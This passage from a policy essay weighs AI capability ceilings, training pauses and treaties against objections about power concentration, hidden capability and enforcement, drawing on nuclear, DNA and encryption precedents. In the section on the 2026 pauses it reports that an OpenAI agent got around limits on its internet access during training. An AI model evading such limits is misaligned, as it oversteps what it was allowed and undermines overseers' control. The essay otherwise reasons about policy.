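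A country that is behind can also use a treaty to catch up, especially if it can cheat. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) rejects arms control for a technology that could amplify a state's power so much. But Ferguson is right to choose China as a coalition partner. Most of the strongest open-weight models on Epoch AI's list come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, so an agreement with China would cover most of the followers. A narrower bargain might be easier to reach. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that all countries share an interest in keeping dangerous AI capabilities from rogue actors, whatever the great powers do about their own capabilities.

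### Power in fewer hands

Jeremy Howard, the AI researcher who opposed making toolmakers liable for misuse, is more worried that regulation would concentrate power. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argues that a law demanding safe models would leave the public with a narrow service, such as a chatbot, while a few companies kept the full model. If AI became very powerful, those companies could dominate everyone else, including governments. He expects that people without access would try to steal the model, bribe someone for it, or train their own, which he thought would cost about $100 million. He also expects that anyone who wanted power would want a seat on the licensing board.

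This counts against regulation only if the law would concentrate power more than an unregulated market would. Howard's own essay gives some reason to doubt that. He describes how companies with the best models use them to build better ones, and how Google's data and customers reinforce each other. Both can happen without a licensing law. He also says limits on models can't be enforced, because people can copy the files and gamers could pool their graphics cards for training. If that were true, the licensed companies wouldn't keep their monopoly for long. He could answer that rich and unscrupulous people would get around the law while everyone else obeyed it.

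Ferguson's objection is strongest against access limits. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to more than 50 large organisations, along with $100 million in credits for using it. Ferguson suspects that the scheme was meant more to show Anthropic's strength to its rivals than as a precaution, and he quotes a critic who calls it a club led by one company. Under a capability ceiling, no company would have the stronger model. But the government would have to obey the ceiling too. If the armed forces were exempt, the institution with the most weapons would also have the most powerful AI in the country.

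In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) take a position between openness and a permanent monopoly. They argue that some models may be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and look for other ways to share them and keep the benefits of openness.

Large companies may also write rules that suit themselves, which economists call regulatory capture. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. According to UA.News, critics found new evidence in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public. One of the company's main lobbyists then promised to revise the draft, including its treatment of state law. The economist Alex Tabarrok is less worried, because he thinks that capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, and that companies lose influence once the public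 cares about an issue.

Concentrated power is bad in itself. But a law meant to prevent loss of control defeats that purpose only if the few who still have powerful AI are more likely to lose control of it than the many would have been. Howard doesn't show this. With fewer developers, there are fewer places where an accident can start, but also fewer outsiders who can study the models and find their faults.

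### Defenders without tools

Howard also expects people to be safer if all the world's experts in computer security and biological weapons can use the best AI. Mythos Preview gives this some support, because it found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used to run firewalls, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Human experts had missed both. A capability limit set below Mythos would have kept the model from the people who repair such software.

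A capability ceiling would have kept Mythos from attackers as well as defenders. It makes defenders worse off only if attackers get the ability from somewhere else, or already know about flaws that defenders could have found. According to Ferguson, Anthropic estimated that others, including open-source developers and foreign programmes, would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months. If a ceiling applied only in America, defenders there might face attackers with better tools in about a year. The ceiling would then defeat its own purpose, because it didn't cover the developers who were catching up.

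Giving everyone the model at once isn't obviously better, and defenders do best if they get it first. An attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender has to find and repair all of them, and hospitals and power companies often take months to install a repair.

### Stored-up chips

A pause on training might leave developers with a large stock of unused computing power. Suppose the computing power available to a leading company for one training run grows fourfold each year, and a two-year pause stops large training runs but not the production of chips. Without the pause, the largest run would grow from 1 unit to 4 after one year and 16 after two. With the pause, the company goes straight from 1 to 16 when the pause ends, and nobody has had a chance to learn from a model trained with 4 units.

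The final figure is the same either way, so the pause doesn't make the most powerful model any stronger. It backfires only if the harm from the sudden jump outweighs the benefit of two extra years of preparation. That could happen if the pause ended all at once, perhaps because a new government repealed it. A regulator can avoid most of the jump by raising the limit in steps, or by restricting chip production as well. Companies would also probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training.

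The length of the pause matters a great deal. At the same rate of growth, a six-week pause lets developers build up only about 17 per cent more computing. They can also build up better methods. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued its smaller research projects while it delayed training its next flagship model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that this research would make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay.

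### Hidden ability

If a high score on a capability test brings restrictions, a developer has a reason to test half-heartedly, train the model to do badly, or keep its best model for internal use. The law backfires if developers build the same models in secret, where outsiders can't notice problems.

The car industry shows how this might work. Volkswagen programmed about 11 million diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road, and in 2015 the company admitted the deception. The emissions rules hadn't made the cars dirtier than they would have been without rules. But they had made the official figures worthless, so regulators needed tests that the company didn't control.

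AI developers also have a reason to advertise what their models can do, since that is what customers pay for. A model that a company hides from regulators but sells to the public wouldn't stay hidden for long. Hiding a model is more attractive if it is most valuable inside the company, where it can help build its successor. A law that applied only to released models would encourage companies to keep such models internal.

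Amodei's proposals for a federal law would also cover internal models. He wants companies to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. He suggests a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve later ones. He also wants independent experts to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. This would make it harder to hide a model, though a company could still keep a project from them.

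OpenAI has proposed tracking models' intelligence by their perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their results are hard to compare. A company could make its model look less capable by choosing a method that gives a worse score.

### Policing AI with AI

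If only a very capable AI system can detect forbidden AI work, a government that wants to enforce a capability ceiling must build a system that exceeds it. Some kinds of enforcement do seem to need AI, such as reading the thousands of messages a day that OpenAI's agents posted in July 2026. Koonin gives the screening of DNA orders as another example. AI can help people design dangerous sequences that aren't on any list, so screening may need better AI just to stay as effective as it is now.

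But existing models can sort messages, compare code with a list of approved methods and flag anything unusual for a person to examine. Inspectors could still use these models under a ceiling set at today's level. Counting chips requires no AI. The argument is therefore stronger against rules that let superhuman systems operate under supervision than against a ban.

A government might still claim it needed an exception and keep an advanced system for enforcement. That would leave both the original danger and the concentration of power that worries Howard.

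### Plutonium, DNA and encryption

Governments have tried to hold back dangerous abilities before. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Diplomacy and American protection of allies helped, but the decisive factor was that a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can look for the plants that make them. Iraq, Libya and North Korea evaded inspectors for a time, so the controls slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but didn't stop it.

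The nuclear case also shows that governments can end up restricting a technology's useful applications while its dangerous ones survive. Ferguson points out that the world has about 12,300 nuclear warheads but only 436 working reactors. That isn't a fair comparison, since one reactor can supply a city. But nuclear power's share of electricity fell from 15.5 per cent in 1996 to 8.6 per cent in 2022, partly, he thinks, because politicians overreacted to accidents.

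In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments until they had discussed the risks. Most did, and in February 1975 the Asilomar conference replaced the moratorium with safety rules. The next year the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines that its grant holders had to follow. It relaxed them within a few years as the experiments proved safer than people had feared. The restraint held mainly because scientists lost only a few months of work on some experiments and few of them had investors waiting. An AI company that stops training may lose customers worth billions of dollars.

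Controls on encryption failed. In the early 1990s, American companies could easily export ordinary software only if its encryption was weak, usually with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found such a key in eight days by trying values on borrowed computers. Strong encryption was already available abroad, because it is a short piece of mathematics that anyone can copy and run. In 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The government lifted most of the controls in 2000.

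The encryption export rules also did some of the harm that critics of AI limits predict, by leaving ordinary people less secure. In 2015, fifteen years after the government dropped the rules, researchers found that attackers could still make many websites and browsers fall back on the weakened encryption that companies had built to comply with them.

A government can restrict the chips used to train a frontier model somewhat as it restricts plutonium, but published weights are as easy to copy as encryption software. A limit on capability therefore has to take effect before a developer publishes the weights.

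### Too useful to restrain?

Koonin's second argument about politics is that giving up more capable AI would deprive citizens of benefits they want, whereas giving up nuclear weapons removes a means of mass destruction that most of them never wanted. Without more capable AI, drug discovery would be slower, cancer diagnosis worse and harvests lower. Doctors, farmers, teachers and programmers would all have reason to complain, and Koonin doubts that any government could resist them for long. He accepts that many Americans dislike AI, but says they mostly object to how companies and the police use it, not to America's place at the frontier.

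This argument concerns the drawbacks and political likelihood of a limit. Even if voters ended a limit after five years, those years might have been useful. The limit would have backfired only if ending it caused a sudden jump in capability, or if the attempt had discredited better rules.

Koonin may also underestimate public support for limits. Ferguson cites a poll in which two-thirds of Americans were concerned about how fast AI was developing and 76 per cent wanted regulation. In 2025, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 48 data centre projects worth $156 billion. Many of them may care more about electricity bills than about superintelligence, but the data centres they block still can't be used to train models. How much patients would lose also depends on the rule. A ceiling on general intelligence that allowed narrow medical systems would sacrifice much less than Koonin's list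 suggests, although it would still rule out a general system that was better at medical research.

The American government has so far been reluctant to impose binding limits. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order on voluntary reviews of new models, saying it might hinder America's lead over China. He signed a weaker version on 2 June. It asks companies to submit powerful models for review 30 days before release, and Koonin notes that it says it must not be interpreted as authorising mandatory licensing. By August the White House had a plan to vet frontier models before wide release, but Trump was sceptical when company leaders called for a slowdown in September. Later that month Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence, with another exchange due by November. The dialogue falls well short of the arms control Ferguson wants,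 but the two governments could use it to discuss arms control.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies went further than governments. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, though he admitted the comparison was imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. OpenAI had just paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. In September it paused training again, more broadly, after an agent got around limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI says the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

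On 12 September, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with him almost at once. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei went further in a second essay on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, from November until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment. It moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and related teams, with more than 100 other employees to follow.

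Amodei called six weeks very substantial, since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The earlier formula implies that rivals can close a gap of that size quite quickly. A single company can therefore risk a short pause but probably not a long one, so Amodei wants federal law to bind its competitors too. One of his principles is to deliberately limit how fast the strongest models advance. The law could restrict the computing power companies use to increase capability, or forbid them to train or deploy models above certain capability levels without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the second approach but would let a regulator set the levels.

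Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered within hours. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved, and companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before moving up a level. A company whose business is building more capable models is thus proposing a movable ceiling on capability. Unlike Amodei, OpenAI didn't say what role the government should have or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

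These proposals show that the leading developers no longer regard capability limits as absurd, but not that the limits would work. The companies may also have commercial motives. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, thinks a slowdown suits the laboratories because each new model costs more than the last, according to UA.News. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, disagrees with slowing down, but he has a commercial interest too, because a slowdown would leave Nvidia with unsold chips.

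Investors, at least, didn't punish Anthropic. Its shares rose 16 per cent on the day of the second essay, but the essay may have had little to do with it, because a broker recommended the shares and they joined a major stock index that same day. Investors might respond differently to a longer pause.

An agreement among the companies could also break competition law, because rivals who jointly restrict what they produce look like a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A statute could remove that obstacle and bind companies that hadn't joined the agreement.

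### Koonin's alternative

Koonin would stop trying to prevent capable AI and instead try to influence who builds it and how. He would require frontier companies in the United States to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to share them confidentially with a government body. He wants more spending on protecting critical infrastructure and securing model weights. He also wants public money for interpretability research, the study of what a model has learned and how it will behave, because regulators could check far more if they understood the models.

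Internationally, he favours narrow agreements over a general treaty. Countries might agree not to build AI that designs biological or chemical weapons, attacks the systems that control nuclear weapons, or kills without meaningful human control. He models these agreements on the screening of DNA orders, where the harm is severe, the forbidden activity has few good uses, and inspectors have something specific to check.

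Most of this is compatible with capability-based regulation. A company can't record its models' capabilities without measuring them, and Koonin says supervisors should be able to require changes before a problem becomes a crisis. That amounts to a capability-based duty, much like those in the milder threshold laws. He objects to ceilings, approval before release and a general treaty.

The most questionable part of Koonin's programme is that it makes American leadership a goal in itself. He thinks that if capable AI is coming anyway, companies answerable to courts and voters should build it first. But China can reason the same way about itself, and each country's effort to stay ahead then gives the other a reason to hurry and take risks. His policy could therefore defeat its own purpose, as he thinks regulation does. It would work best if frontier AI stayed safe enough for the leader to control,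 which supporters of a capability ceiling doubt.
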